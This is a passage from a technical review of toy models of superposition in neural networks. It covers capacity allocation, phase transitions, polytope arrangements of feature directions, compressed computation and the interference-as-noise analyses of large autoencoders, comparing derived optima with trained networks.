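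McGrath also found that the minimum can move smoothly as p changes, and that it often lies near a candidate without coinciding with it. For example, at I = 1 and p = 0.5, the best antipodal pair with equal lengths has arrows about 1.05 long. The features partly cancel when both are active, and slightly longer arrows offset some of that. This lowers the loss only slightly, from 0.0833 to 0.0813. McGrath used the smooth movement to explain a blurry patch in the trained phase diagram, near the point where the regions of the three candidates meet. The switch between the antipodal and confused-feature solutions, however, appeared to be discontinuous.

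Some settings have two separate minima, each with its own basin of attraction (the starting weights from which gradient descent reaches it). McGrath reported that near a transition the global minimum can have a considerably smaller basin than a local one, so most runs could end at the worse solution. For example, in the model without biases at I = 1, two small starting weights with the same sign keep that sign under small gradient steps and end at the fourth solution. Half of all random starts have weights with the same sign, and at p = 0.1 these runs end with a loss of 0.031, about nine times that of the antipodal solution.

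### Comparing the candidates with trained networks

To test the two-feature calculation, Elhage and colleagues trained ten networks at each point on a grid, varying the importance of the second feature from 0.1 to 10 and p from 1 to 0.01. At each point they discarded the network with the highest loss and averaged the other nine. The resulting phase diagram had the same three regions as the calculated one, with mostly sharp boundaries.

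The agreement supports the calculation as a rough guide, but near the boundaries a mixture of two solutions can look the same, once averaged, as a smooth movement of the minimum. Only the worst run was discarded, so the average also includes any others that stopped at a local minimum. For a different set of small networks, with a ReLU on the hidden layer, the team trained 1,000 networks per setting and showed only the one with the lowest loss, which is a better way to look for the optimum. *Superposition, Phase Diagrams, and Regularization* also compares a calculated diagram with a trained one, which was noisy and matched only approximately.

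Elhage and colleagues repeated the comparison with three features in two dimensions. They considered four options: dropping the third feature, dropping one of the other two, having the third share a dimension with one of the others, or having the other two share a dimension while the third gets its own. They did not include the triangle among these options.

Leaving out the triangle did no harm for equally important features, no biases and arrows of length 1, because its loss is slightly higher than that of a pair plus a dedicated dimension. The pair plus a dedicated dimension has a loss of p²/3, since errors occur only when both members of the pair are active. The triangle also reproduces a single active feature exactly. When two features are active, the readout of each is wrong by its own value or half the other's, whichever is smaller. The average square of that error is 1/16. With two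 such errors for each of three possible pairs, the triangle's loss is about 3p²/8 when p is small.

If the features are either 0 or 1, the order reverses, and the triangle is better when the features are rare. The pair's loss is now 2p² and the triangle's is about 1.5p². In this simplified comparison, the remark by Elhage and colleagues that the triangle is optimal is therefore true for these features but false for the uniformly distributed values they used. The shape of the optimum can thus depend on how the feature values are distributed, which nobody knows for the features of a language model.

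### From pairs to polytopes

Trained networks with more features and dimensions produced a wider range of shapes. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, and divided the number of dimensions by the number of features represented. As the features became rarer, this ratio stayed near 1/2 over a wide range of p, because the networks stored their features in antipodal pairs. The limit of 2m directions helps explain why. A network can represent up to 2m features without any error on inputs with one active feature, but every feature beyond that adds positive interference.

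The average conceals differences between features, so the team also measured how much of a dimension each one occupies. This is its capacity (they called it dimensionality):

Cᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖⁴ / Σⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

A feature perpendicular to all others has capacity 1. In an antipodal pair with arrows of length 1, each feature overlaps fully with itself and with its partner, so its capacity is 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. In a triangle, the two other overlaps are −1/2 each, which gives 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3. The measured capacities clustered at a few such fractions:

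| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Capacity of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Antipodal pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

Eight electric charges that repel each other on the surface of a sphere settle into a square antiprism, which is a cube with one face twisted by 45°. Finding such arrangements is called the Thomson problem, and L₁ leads to a version of it. If a fixed number of features have arrows of length 1 and there are no biases, the benefit term is constant, so minimising the loss means spreading points over a sphere so that they interfere as little as possible.

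The networks usually combined several small shapes in perpendicular subspaces. For example, five charges on a sphere form a triangular bipyramid, a triangle with one point above it and one below. Elhage and colleagues found that features in the triangle had capacity 2/3 and features in the vertical pair had capacity 1/2, rather than each having an equal 3/5 share of the three dimensions, because the triangle and the pair are perpendicular and do not interfere with each other.

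Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues later proved part of this pattern in *Spectral Superposition* (2026). When the features use up all the available capacity, they must fall into perpendicular groups, and the arrows of each group must spread evenly over its subspace. The proof covers the shapes in the table, but it assumes that the capacity is used up. The data determine which of the permitted shapes has the lowest loss.

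Elhage and colleagues traced the losses directly for one pair of shapes. They trained networks with five features in two dimensions. When all five had p = 0.05, they formed a regular pentagon. As one feature was made rarer, the others moved towards it and the pentagon stretched. Once that feature was about 2.5 times rarer than the rest, the lowest-loss solution no longer represented it, and the other four formed two antipodal pairs.

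This experiment gives better evidence of a first-order transition than the three fixed candidates do, because training could have found intermediate weights. The team also plotted the losses of networks that got stuck in the worse of the two shapes. This let them follow each shape past the point where it stopped being the best, and the two loss curves crossed at the transition. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) gives the loss in closed form for the limit in which exactly one feature is active, so one can check which polygons are critical points.

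Elhage and colleagues wrote that these shapes seemed "too elegant to be true" and were probably at least partly peculiar to the toy model. Two of them, Tom Henighan and Chris Olah, later commented that the shapes are cleaner when more features compete for space and when training lasts longer. A less tidy arrangement may therefore come from a network that has not finished training.

### Replications

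Several researchers reproduced the results before or soon after publication, using an early draft and their own code. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research and McGrath reproduced the phase diagrams. Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing of OpenAI reproduced the clustering of capacities "with very little fuss", and Spencer Becker-Kahn and Marius Hobbhahn reproduced other parts. A notebook from 2024 recreates every plot in the paper by Elhage and colleagues.

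These replications make it unlikely that a programming error explains the results. They don't test whether the results extend beyond this model, and Sachan's work suggests limits, because the phase diagrams looked quite different when he replaced the ReLU with other activation functions. Redwood's follow-up study used a variant of the model in which the optimal division of capacity can be calculated directly.

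A more recent replication shows that a network that hasn't finished training can be mistaken for an optimal one. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained three networks for each setting, all with 20 dimensions and with 20 to 160 equally important features. With 20 features, every feature can have its own dimension, so the optimum has no superposition. But after 1,500 training steps, about 8% of features shared dimensions at p = 0.05, and about 82% did at p = 0.01. After 8,000 steps, none did. A rare feature appears in few training batches, so the network needs more steps to separate it from the others. Someone who stopped at 1,500 steps could have wrongly concluded that rarity alone causes superposition, even when there is room for every feature.

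Bal also reported a third regime, "diffuse sharing", in networks with 160 features and p = 0.01. Every feature had a long arrow but a capacity of only about 0.08, below the threshold for counting as represented. The low value seems to come from Bal's formula, which has ‖Wᵢ‖² in the numerator instead of the ‖Wᵢ‖⁴ in the definition above. The average squared length was 1.40, so that definition gives a capacity of about 0.11. Dividing 20 dimensions equally among 160 features would give each 0.125, which suggests that these networks show ordinary superposition with nearly all of the capacity in use.

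## How an optimal network divides its dimensions among features

Comparing hand-written candidates can miss the true optimum, as McGrath's fourth solution showed. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) avoided this problem by using a model that can be solved exactly. It treated capacity as a limited amount to divide among the features and worked out which division gives the lowest loss.

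### Why capacity is limited

A feature's capacity, Cᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖⁴ / Σⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)², is the share of a dimension it occupies, and is defined as 0 if Wᵢ = 0. The total capacity of all features cannot exceed m, the number of dimensions, but it can be lower. In the pentagon, five features with capacity 2/5 each add up to 2, so they fill both dimensions. Two feature vectors of equal length at 60° in a plane have capacity 0.8 each, which leaves 0.4 of a dimension unused.

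To see why, suppose the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Then Cᵢ is the fraction of the variance in feature i's linear readout that comes from feature i itself, which is also the squared correlation between the feature and its readout. We can rewrite the m hidden numbers as m uncorrelated combinations of the features, each with variance 1. The squared correlations of one combination with all n features add up to 1, so those of all m combinations add up to m. The squared correlation of feature i with any linear readout is at most the sum of its squared correlations with the m combinations, so the capacities add up to at most m. The bound holds for any data because capacity depends only on W.

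The total equals m only if each feature's direction is also its best linear readout. This condition fails for the two arrows at 60°, because a readout perpendicular to the second arrow would recover the first feature without interference.

### Dividing the budget

The loss depends on the capacities and on other properties of W, such as the lengths of the arrows. For each division of capacity, Scherlis and colleagues set these other properties to the values that minimise the loss. The remaining problem is to choose capacities between 0 and 1, totalling at most m, to minimise the loss. If extra capacity never raises the loss, some optimum has capacities totalling exactly m.

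The marginal benefit of capacity for a feature is the rate at which the loss falls as that feature gets more capacity, −∂L/∂Cᵢ. Suppose two features share dimensions and have marginal benefits of 5 and 3. Moving 0.01 of capacity from the second to the first lowers the loss by about 0.02, so the original division was not optimal. At the optimum, all features with capacities strictly between 0 and 1 have the same marginal benefit. A feature with its own dimension can have a higher marginal benefit because its capacity can't increase further, and an ignored feature can have a lower one.

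Equal marginal benefits do not guarantee an optimum, however. Two equally important features with capacity 1/2 each always satisfy the rule. If returns diminish, so that each extra amount of capacity helps less than the one before, moving capacity from one feature to the other raises the loss, and sharing is best. If returns increase, moving capacity lowers the loss, which keeps falling until one feature has the whole dimension and the other has nothing.

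This argument works for any loss and any measure of capacity, provided that extra capacity never increases the loss and that every permitted division of capacity has a weight matrix that produces it. Scherlis and colleagues proved that such a matrix always exists for capacity as defined above. Whether returns to capacity diminish depends on the model and the data.

### A model with an exact solution

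In their main example, the network has to compute a weighted sum of squares,

y = Σᵢ vᵢxᵢ²

Here the importance of a feature is its coefficient vᵢ in the target, whereas in the toy autoencoder it was a weight on the feature's error. Each of the m neurons takes a weighted sum of the features and squares it, and the network adds up the results and a bias. With n neurons, it could give every feature its own neuron and compute y exactly. With fewer, it must ignore some features or let several share a neuron. A neuron that two features share computes

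(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂)² = w₁²x₁² + w₂²x₂² + 2w₁w₂x₁x₂

The last term is an error, because the target does not depend on the product x₁x₂. This term is zero unless both features are active.

Scherlis and colleagues assume that the features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Their kurtosis κ is then the average of x⁴, which is high when most of the variance comes from rare, large values. With the best bias, the expected squared error is

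L = (κ − 1) Σᵢ (‖Wᵢ‖² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σᵢ≠ⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

The first sum measures how badly the network reproduces the true correlations between the features' squares and the target. The second measures spurious ("hallucinated") correlations, which come from products such as x₁x₂. As κ rises, errors in the true correlations count more in the loss relative to spurious ones, so representing more features can lower the loss even if it adds some spurious correlations.

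Let aᵢ stand for the squared length ‖Wᵢ‖². The definition of capacity turns the loss into

L = (κ − 1) Σᵢ (aᵢ − vᵢ)² + 2 Σᵢ aᵢ² (1/Cᵢ − 1)

so the angles between the arrows affect the loss only through the capacities. The marginal benefit of capacity for feature i is 2aᵢ²/Cᵢ². With the best length for each capacity, this becomes

2 [ (κ − 1)vᵢ / ((κ − 3)Cᵢ + 2) ]²

If κ is above 3, the denominator grows with Cᵢ, so returns diminish and features can share dimensions. If κ is below 3, returns increase, and the m most important features each get a dimension while the rest get nothing. At exactly 3, the kurtosis of a normal distribution, the marginal benefit does not change with capacity, so if all features are equally important, every division that uses the whole budget is equally good.

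For κ above 3, equal marginal benefits mean that aᵢ/Cᵢ has the same value λ for all features that share. Solving for the capacity gives

Cᵢ = [ (κ − 1)vᵢ/λ − 2 ] / (κ − 3)

where negative results become 0, results above 1 become 1, and λ takes the value that makes the capacities add up to m. A feature gets its own dimension if vᵢ is at least λ, and none if vᵢ is at most 2λ/(κ − 1). Among the features that share, the most important can therefore be at most (κ − 1)/2 times as important as the least important.

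Sparsity raises kurtosis. If an active feature takes a uniformly random value between −c and c, then κ = 9/(5p), which exceeds 3 when p is below 0.6. At p = 0.01, κ is 180, and features can share dimensions even if one is almost 90 times as important as another. The threshold in p also depends on how the active values are distributed. If an active feature is always either −c or c, then κ = 1/p and sharing requires p below 1/3. A feature that is never zero can also have a kurtosis above 3 if it occasionally takes very large values. Shi and colleagues caution against applying the threshold to other models without checking the assumptions about the features and the loss. The toy autoencoder, for example, has features that are never negative, so their mean is not 0.

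### Two features with one dimension

Take two features with importances V and 1, one dimension, and κ = 7, which corresponds to p of about 0.26 for the uniform features above. The formula gives C₁ = 1.5V/λ − 0.5 and C₂ = 1.5/λ − 0.5. These must add up to 1, so λ = 0.75(1 + V) and

C₁ = 2V/(1 + V) − 1/2

This is 0 at V = 1/3 and 1 at V = 3, so the features share the dimension when V is between them.

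| V | Capacity of feature 1 | Capacity of feature 2 | Lowest loss | Loss if the less important feature is ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 1/2 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 1.31 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 5.25 | 6.00 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

(At V = 1, the features are equally important, and either can be the one to ignore.)

At V = 2, the squared lengths are 1.875 and 0.375, compared with targets of 2 and 1, so the network computes the important feature almost correctly and strongly underestimates the other. Sharing lowers the loss by an eighth at V = 2 and by half at V = 1.

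With κ = 2, which corresponds to p = 0.9, sharing no longer lowers the loss. For two equally important features, the best equal split has a loss of 1.33, whereas ignoring one of them has a loss of 1.

The phase diagram of this model therefore has both abrupt and gradual transitions. If κ is below 3, feature 1 jumps from no capacity to a full dimension as soon as V passes 1. If κ is 7, its capacity rises gradually between V = 1/3 and V = 3. The abrupt boundary ends at κ = 3, V = 1. Scherlis and colleagues compare this to a critical point in physics, but note that the capacity still has kinks at the edges of the shared region.

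### Comparison with trained networks

Scherlis and colleagues compared the formula with trained networks that had six features and three neurons. Five features had importance 1, and they varied the importance V of the sixth. At a kurtosis of κ = 7, the formula predicts that the sixth feature shares dimensions when V is between about 0.45 and 1.67. Greater sparsity widens this range, but the sixth feature gets its own dimension at any kurtosis if V is at least 2.5.

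Both the trained and calculated phase diagrams showed an abrupt switch at low kurtosis and a shared region that widened as the features became sparser. The agreement is qualitative, since Scherlis and colleagues compared the diagrams side by side without reporting a statistical test of the fit. Still, it is better evidence about whether training reaches the optimum than a match with a favoured candidate solution would be, because the formula gives the minimum over all possible weights.

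### Perpendicular blocks

Scherlis and colleagues call a weight matrix efficient if its capacities add up to m. In 2022 they proved that the arrows of every efficient matrix form the perpendicular groups, or blocks, that Ivanov and colleagues later described. The arrows within a block are evenly spread, an arrangement mathematicians call a tight frame. The capacities in a block add up to its number of dimensions, and each feature's capacity is proportional to the squared length of its arrow.

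At one extreme, every represented feature has its own one-dimensional block. At the other, all features share a single large block. Capacity can be divided in any way within that block, but the division fixes the relative lengths of the arrows. With many small blocks, the lengths can vary more freely because each block can be scaled separately, but the capacities in each block must add up to a whole number.

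In the quadratic model, all the features that share dimensions form one large block. The loss already favours squared lengths proportional to capacity, so small blocks have no advantage. The toy autoencoder tends to form small blocks, such as antipodal pairs. Small blocks are easier to interpret, since a suitable rotation of the hidden space gives neurons that each respond to only a few features.

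Capacity does not determine the loss of the toy autoencoder. For example, four equally important features in two dimensions could form two perpendicular antipodal pairs, or their arrows could point at 0°, 45°, 90° and 135°. Both arrangements give every feature a capacity of 1/2, so with equal arrow lengths they have the same loss in the quadratic model, which ignores the sign of an overlap. In the toy autoencoder, however, the antipodal pairs cause no error when only one feature is active, while the second arrangement has positive overlaps that a ReLU alone does not remove.

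The theorem assumes that trained networks use up their capacity. Ivanov and colleagues tested this in 3,200 training runs of the toy autoencoder, with 1,024 equally important features, between 16 and 512 dimensions, and sparsity from 0 to 0.99. The total capacity was close to the number of dimensions, m, throughout, though slightly lower when the features were very sparse.

The total was not exactly m, so they also worked out what follows if it falls short by a small fraction ε. Some features may then deviate from the block structure, but they can take up only a small part of the budget. For example, if the shortfall is 1%, features whose capacity is at least 10% below what their best linear readout would give them can occupy at most a tenth of the dimensions, counting each feature at its best-readout capacity.

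Ivanov and colleagues checked the assumption only in toy models, so the theorem does not yet apply to language models. Even where the theorem holds, it does not show that a network is at an optimum, because an efficient matrix can represent the wrong features or give too much capacity to unimportant ones.

### Changing the activation function and the output

To find out how much the phase diagram depends on the model, Scherlis and colleagues trained their own network and the toy autoencoder with each of three activation functions: squaring, ReLU and GeLU (a smoothed ReLU). In their own network, they changed the target function to match the activation function. That network's phase diagrams kept the same general shape, with an abrupt transition for mildly sparse features and a gradual one for very sparse features.

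The toy autoencoder had a wider shared region, much of it with capacities close to 1/2, as in antipodal pairs. With six features in three dimensions, a feature could share a dimension even if it was orders of magnitude more important than the others. This did not happen with six features in five dimensions or in the network that computes a sum. For that network, the exact solution for squaring rules it out above V = 2.5. Some details varied with the activation function. Diminishing returns can therefore explain sharing in both models, but a phase diagram for one model does not give the boundaries for the other.

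### When the loss decides whether neurons are shared

Unlike the toy autoencoder, which only reconstructs its features, the quadratic model computes something new from them. A network performs computation in superposition when it computes more nonlinear functions than it has neurons. A series of papers on one small network suggests that whether a network does this can depend on how the loss penalizes large errors.

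Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) built the network in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* to test a method for splitting weights into meaningful components. It takes 100 sparse features xᵢ, with values between −1 and 1, and must output xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ) for each using only 50 ReLU neurons. A fixed random matrix first assigns each feature a direction in a 1,000-dimensional space. A residual connection carries the input past the neurons and adds it to their output, so the neurons only need to supply ReLU(xᵢ).

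The obvious solution uses one neuron for each of 50 features and ignores the other 50. An ignored feature has an average squared error of 1/6 when it is active, so the average over all 100 features is 1/12, or about 0.083. The trained network had a lower error, and each of its neurons contributed to many features. Braun and colleagues called this "compressed computation" because they were unsure whether it was the same as computation in superposition.

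Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to the random directions. These are not exactly perpendicular, so the residual connection mixes a little of each feature into the outputs for the others. To produce the right output, the neurons have to correct this mixing as well as compute the ReLUs. Their actual target is

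ReLU(x) + Mx

where the matrix M contains the corrections. The network was therefore solving a different problem from the one its designers had in mind, a case of the second premise failing.

When Bhagat and colleagues set M to zero, the network no longer beat the obvious solution on sparse inputs. A network trained with mixing lost its advantage as soon as they continued training without it. They also tried random matrices M of different sizes. The loss fell as the typical entry grew to about 0.03, roughly the overlap between random directions in 1,000 dimensions, and then rose. The neurons' weights lay mostly in a 50-dimensional subspace determined by M.

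These experiments show that the advantage depended on the mixing, but they only partly explain how the mixing produced it. Bhagat and colleagues constructed a solution from M alone that beat the 0.083 baseline but did not match the trained network. The baseline assumes that M is zero, and they did not work out how well the obvious solution could do if adjusted for the mixing. Shi and colleagues note that the curves come from single runs, without error bars.

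In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the residual connection and trained the network to minimise the average fourth power of the error instead of its square. The target is now ReLU(xᵢ), and each of the 100 features is active with probability 0.02, so an input has two active features on average.

The fourth power penalises large errors more heavily than the square does. Suppose that one solution has an error of 1 on half the outputs and none on the rest, while another has an error of 0.8 on all of them. The uneven solution has the lower average squared error (0.5 against 0.64), but the even solution has the lower average fourth power (0.41 against 0.5).

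Under squared loss, the trained networks learned half the features and ignored the others. The standard deviation of the error across features, divided by its mean, was 0.999. It would be exactly 1 if half the features had no error and the others all had the same error. With loss exponents of 2.5, 3, 4, 6 and 8, the error was nearly the same for every feature. The ratio was between 0.028 and 0.046, and it varied by at most 0.003 across ten random starts. Under fourth-power loss, ignoring half the features gave about 28 times the loss of the trained network, or about 26 times with a constant offset for the ignored features.

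Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also worked out most of the mechanism. Each feature activates its own set of 5 to 7 neurons, called its codeword, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. The output weights recover a feature from its codeword by approximately inverting the input weights. To test this, they moved the neuron activations produced by one feature to the codeword of another. For every pair with codewords of equal length, the second feature then had the largest output.

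Given the codewords, three numbers describe the network fairly well: one input weight for neurons in the codeword, one for all other neurons, and a scale for the output weights. A network built from this description had 1.13 times the trained network's loss, and the best network with hand-designed codewords had 1.12 times. Sharing neurons reduces accuracy, since the output for an active feature is only about 81% of the correct value. Weaker outputs reduce interference with the many inactive features.

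These tests are good evidence that the network computes in superposition, but they do not show that its weights are optimal. The paper compares the trained network with several constructed solutions but does not derive the minimum of either loss. A higher exponent might make codewords the best solution, or it might only make them easier for gradient descent to find.

Squared loss does not always prevent shared computation either, since the quadratic model of Scherlis and colleagues shares neurons under it. One likely reason for the difference is that the quadratic model adds everything into a single number, while in the compressed-computation network an active feature can cause errors in 99 other outputs.

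## The optimum of toy autoencoders with thousands of features

Scherlis and colleagues could solve their quadratic model exactly because its loss depends only on the lengths and capacities of the arrows. The toy autoencoder's loss has no such simple form because of its ReLU. With five features, a researcher can compare the pentagon with other shapes, but 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions have too many possible arrangements to compare. Large networks are easier to analyse in one respect, because the interference on each feature comes from so many sources that only its overall size matters.

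### Interference as noise

Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger (2024), in *The Persian Rug*, used this to reduce the loss to a function of three numbers. Let M be the matrix that turns the n inputs into n readouts, before the bias and the ReLU (in the toy autoencoder, M = WᵀW). Output i is

x′ᵢ = ReLU(Mᵢᵢxᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ Mᵢⱼxⱼ + bᵢ)

In the pentagon, the sum usually contains at most one active feature, whose effect depends on the exact angle between two arrows. In a large network, dozens of features may be active at once, each adding a small positive or negative amount. By the central limit theorem, their sum approximately follows a normal (Gaussian) distribution, which has only a mean and a variance. The bias can cancel the mean. If the network also treats all features alike, every output has the form

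x′ = ReLU(a(x + ν) + b)

where a is the gain (the diagonal entry of M), b is the bias and ν is normal noise with variance σ². The interference is not truly random, since the input determines it completely. But output i depends on a single readout, which does not show how much of it is signal.

Writing u for the strength of an active feature, the loss per feature is

L = (1 − p) E[ReLU(aν + b)²] + p E[(u − ReLU(a(u + ν) + b))²]

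The first term is the noise that leaks into the outputs of inactive features. Since most features are inactive, even a small leak into each one adds substantially to the loss. A negative bias blocks most of this noise but also weakens the active features, which a gain above 1 partly offsets. In one trained network with 512 features and p = 0.045, the gain was 1.29 and the bias was −0.18. Without noise, this network would turn a feature strength of 1 into 1.11 and a strength of 0.5 into 0.47, and it would output zero for anything below 0.14.

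Training can choose a and b freely. The noise, however, has a minimum that depends on n, m and p.

### The Persian rug

To check whether networks treat features alike, Cowsik and colleagues trained autoencoders with up to 8,192 equally frequent and equally important features, for a range of p and m/n. The encoder and decoder had separate ("untied") weights, so M was the product of two different matrices. As n grew, the diagonal entries of M became nearly equal, and so did the biases and the total squared interference in each row. The normal approximation requires that no small group of entries dominate a row, and none did. The individual off-diagonal entries still varied like noise, so the symmetry between features was only statistical.

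The lower bound on the noise follows from the number of dimensions:

1. Rescale M so that every diagonal entry is 1. The diagonal then adds up to n.
2. This total is also the sum of M's eigenvalues, and at most m of them are nonzero because all information passes through m dimensions.
3. The squares of all entries of M add up to at least the sum of the squared eigenvalues. That sum is smallest, at n²/m, when all m eigenvalues are equal.
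4. Subtracting the n diagonal entries leaves an average of at least n/m − 1 per row.
5. Each squared entry multiplies the variance of one feature, which is p/3 − p²/4 for strengths between 0 and 1.

Together these give

σ² ≥ ((4p − 3p²)/12)(n/m − 1)

With p = 0.01, σ is at least 0.17 for ten features per dimension and at least 0.40 for fifty. The latter is almost as large as the average strength of an active feature.

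A matrix reaches the bound only if it is symmetric and its nonzero eigenvalues are all equal, so the arrows form a tight frame. Cowsik and colleagues built such a matrix by hand. They took a Hadamard matrix, an n × n grid of +1s and −1s whose rows are perpendicular to each other, and picked m of its columns. Entry Mᵢⱼ of the new matrix is the average, over those columns, of the product of the entries in rows i and j. The diagonal entries equal 1 because they are averages of squares. Every row has exactly the same amount of interference. For n = 256 and m = 40, a plot of the matrix shows a fractal pattern like a Persian rug.

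After a and b were tuned numerically, the hand-built network had essentially the same loss as trained networks over the whole range of m/n. The trained weights showed no fractal pattern, so the pattern makes no difference to the loss. This limits what the optimum can explain in a large network. It explains the angles between the arrows when there are five features, but with thousands it explains the gain, the bias and the typical overlap, and not why two particular features overlap by 0.02 rather than −0.03.

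The three-number loss also shows how quickly adding dimensions reduces the loss. When m/n is close to zero, the noise is much larger than the signal, and the loss per feature is about p/3, the same as ignoring the feature. Once m/n is well above p, the loss is of order p²n/m, up to a logarithmic factor. For p = 0.001 and ten features per dimension, p/3 is 0.00033 and p²n/m is 0.00001. The logarithm comes from the bias, which has to be about √log(1/p) times as large as σ to keep the outputs of inactive features near zero. The bias also shrinks the outputs of active features by a similar amount.

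### What the matching losses establish

Cowsik and colleagues also derived a lower bound of order p²n/m that covers decoders other than the ReLU. It holds for any function applied to each readout separately, and for decoders that also discard some outputs, for example by keeping only the largest. Even given which features are active, such a decoder receives u + ν and cannot recover u exactly. They concluded that changing the activation function in these ways could improve the loss by at most a constant factor. But their upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of log(1/p), about 7 at p = 0.001. A decoder that removed small readings without shrinking large ones might reduce the loss by part of that factor.

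Decoders that use all the readouts together can do much better. Methods from compressed sensing, which reconstructs sparse signals from few measurements, can recover the input exactly if m is large enough. According to Shi and colleagues, the width these methods need grows only linearly with the number of active features, apart from a logarithmic factor. A single linear map that has to work for every combination of active features needs a width that grows almost as fast as the square of the number of active features.

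The bound on the noise assumes that all diagonal entries of M are equal, so the Persian rug is the best symmetric solution. Trained networks reach its loss, but a solution that treats identical features differently might have a lower loss.

### When identical features are treated differently

Guo and colleagues found such solutions in the toy autoencoder with tied weights. In their main experiment, n was 10,000 and the mean number of active features per input, Ē = np, was 50. All features were equally frequent and equally important, and their strengths when active were distributed uniformly between 0 and 2. Even so, the features in narrow networks split into two groups, one with arrows of length of order 1 and the other with arrows of almost no length. As m increased, more features joined the first group, until the two groups merged at a critical width m*. From about m = 350, all features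 had arrows of nearly the same length.

Nothing in the data distinguishes the dropped features from the others, so the loss can explain how many a network drops but not which ones.

To calculate that number, the team assumed that r features share one arrow length and one bias, while the other n − r have no arrow. Dropping a feature adds the variance of its value to the loss, roughly p(v̄² + σᵥ²), where v̄ and σᵥ are the mean and standard deviation of its strength when active. For the r represented features, they used the normal approximation with the smallest possible noise. They then chose r, the arrow length and the bias to minimise the total loss. They called this the partial random projection approximation, because when m is much smaller than r, the minimum noise is close to the noise from randomly chosen directions.

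The result fits the idea that returns to capacity increase at first and diminish later. In this approximation, the noise on a represented feature depends only on m/r, the share of a dimension it gets. A very small share helps very little, because the bias that suppresses the noise also suppresses the signal. A narrow network therefore does best by giving some features a useful share and the rest nothing.

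For very sparse inputs, a represented feature costs about 2σᵥ²p²(r/m) log(1/p). Minimising the total gives r = n·m/m* below the critical width, which is

m* = (4σᵥ² / (v̄² + σᵥ²)) Ē log(n/Ē)

For strengths between 0 and 2, the fraction equals 1, so the formula gives m* = 265 in the main experiment. The table compares the losses that follow from these formulas, as fractions of the loss of a network that drops every feature:

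| Width | Share of features represented | Loss with that share | Loss if all features are represented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m* | 50% | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 0.75 m* | 75% | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| m* | 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 m* | 100% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

At half the critical width m*, a fully represented feature contributes exactly as much loss as a dropped one. The width must be twice that before the optimum represents every feature, because each additional feature also adds noise to all the others. At 0.75 m*, the optimum and the solution that represents every feature differ in a quarter of their features, but their losses differ by only about 6%. A small error in the loss can therefore accompany a large error in the structure.

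The simple formula for m* is only a rough guide. It assumes that log(n/Ē) is much larger than 1, but in the main experiment it was 5.3. The formula also implies that m* rises with the spread of the strengths, whereas in trained networks m* fell. When Guo and colleagues instead minimised the approximate loss numerically, they reproduced the fall, and both the number of represented features and the loss agreed well with trained networks.

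The loss depends on the data differently on either side of the transition. Well below m*, most of it comes from dropped features. It is close to p(v̄² + σᵥ²) per feature, so it grows in proportion to Ē and hardly depends on the width. Well above m*, it comes from interference and is about

L = (2σᵥ²Ē² / (mn)) log(n/Ē)

Doubling Ē then almost quadruples the loss, and doubling the width halves it. A proposed scaling law for language models is also based on this relation between width and loss.

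### Did training reach the optimum?

Guo and colleagues trained for 30,000 steps and found that continuing to 50,000 changed nothing. In the settings they repeated with ten random starts, the loss and the share of represented features barely varied.

The biases of dropped features did miss the optimum. Each should equal the feature's average value, pv̄, but in the trained networks they were usually negative. A negative bias kept the output at zero, so the gradient on the bias vanished. At p = 0.005 this raises the loss on a dropped feature by only about 0.4%. The same mechanism could keep a feature from coming back once training has dropped it, so a network might end up with too few features. The predicted and measured numbers agree, which suggests that this did not happen on a large scale. However, the prediction is only the best of the two-group solutions, and nobody has proved that no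 other arrangement does better.

Above m*, trained networks had a slightly lower loss than predicted. To find out why, the team trained networks whose arrows were constrained to equal length, which behaved almost like unconstrained ones in this range. With ten active features on average, the noise was close to normal at small widths but skewed at larger ones, with fewer large positive values. Only large positive values get past the bias, so the learned overlaps reduced leakage without reducing the variance. The skew faded as m/n approached zero.

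### Uneven frequencies

Real features are unlikely to be equally common, so Guo and colleagues also made the frequency of the i-th feature proportional to i^(−ε). With ε = 0.2 and 10,000 features, the most common feature is about five times as frequent as the average one. As the width grew, common features gained arrows first and rare ones last, which raised the critical width. Common features took up a larger share of the dimensions and so had less interference, which lowered the loss. They needed less filtering, so their arrows were shorter and their biases less negative.

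The equal-share approximation does not predict this fall in the loss. A correction for small differences in frequency got the direction of all these changes right but overestimated their size. The division into two groups was clear only up to an ε of about 1. At ε = 2, the arrow lengths varied continuously, so there was no definite number of represented features and no critical width.

Correlations matter too. With 20 active features on average, making that number vary more from input to input also raised the critical width.

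### Do the two results conflict?

Cowsik and colleagues reported that symmetry emerged at every combination of p and m/n as n grew, but the networks of Guo and colleagues lost this symmetry at small widths. The different ranges of strengths, 0 to 1 in one study and 0 to 2 in the other, cannot explain the disagreement, because doubling all strengths and biases only multiplies the loss by four.

Untied weights also do not change which solution is better. The Persian rug matrix is symmetric with no negative eigenvalues, so a network with tied weights can produce it. A network with untied weights can produce any solution that tied weights can, including one that drops features. So if dropping features has a lower loss than the best symmetric solution in one model, it does in the other too. Untied weights could still affect where training ends.

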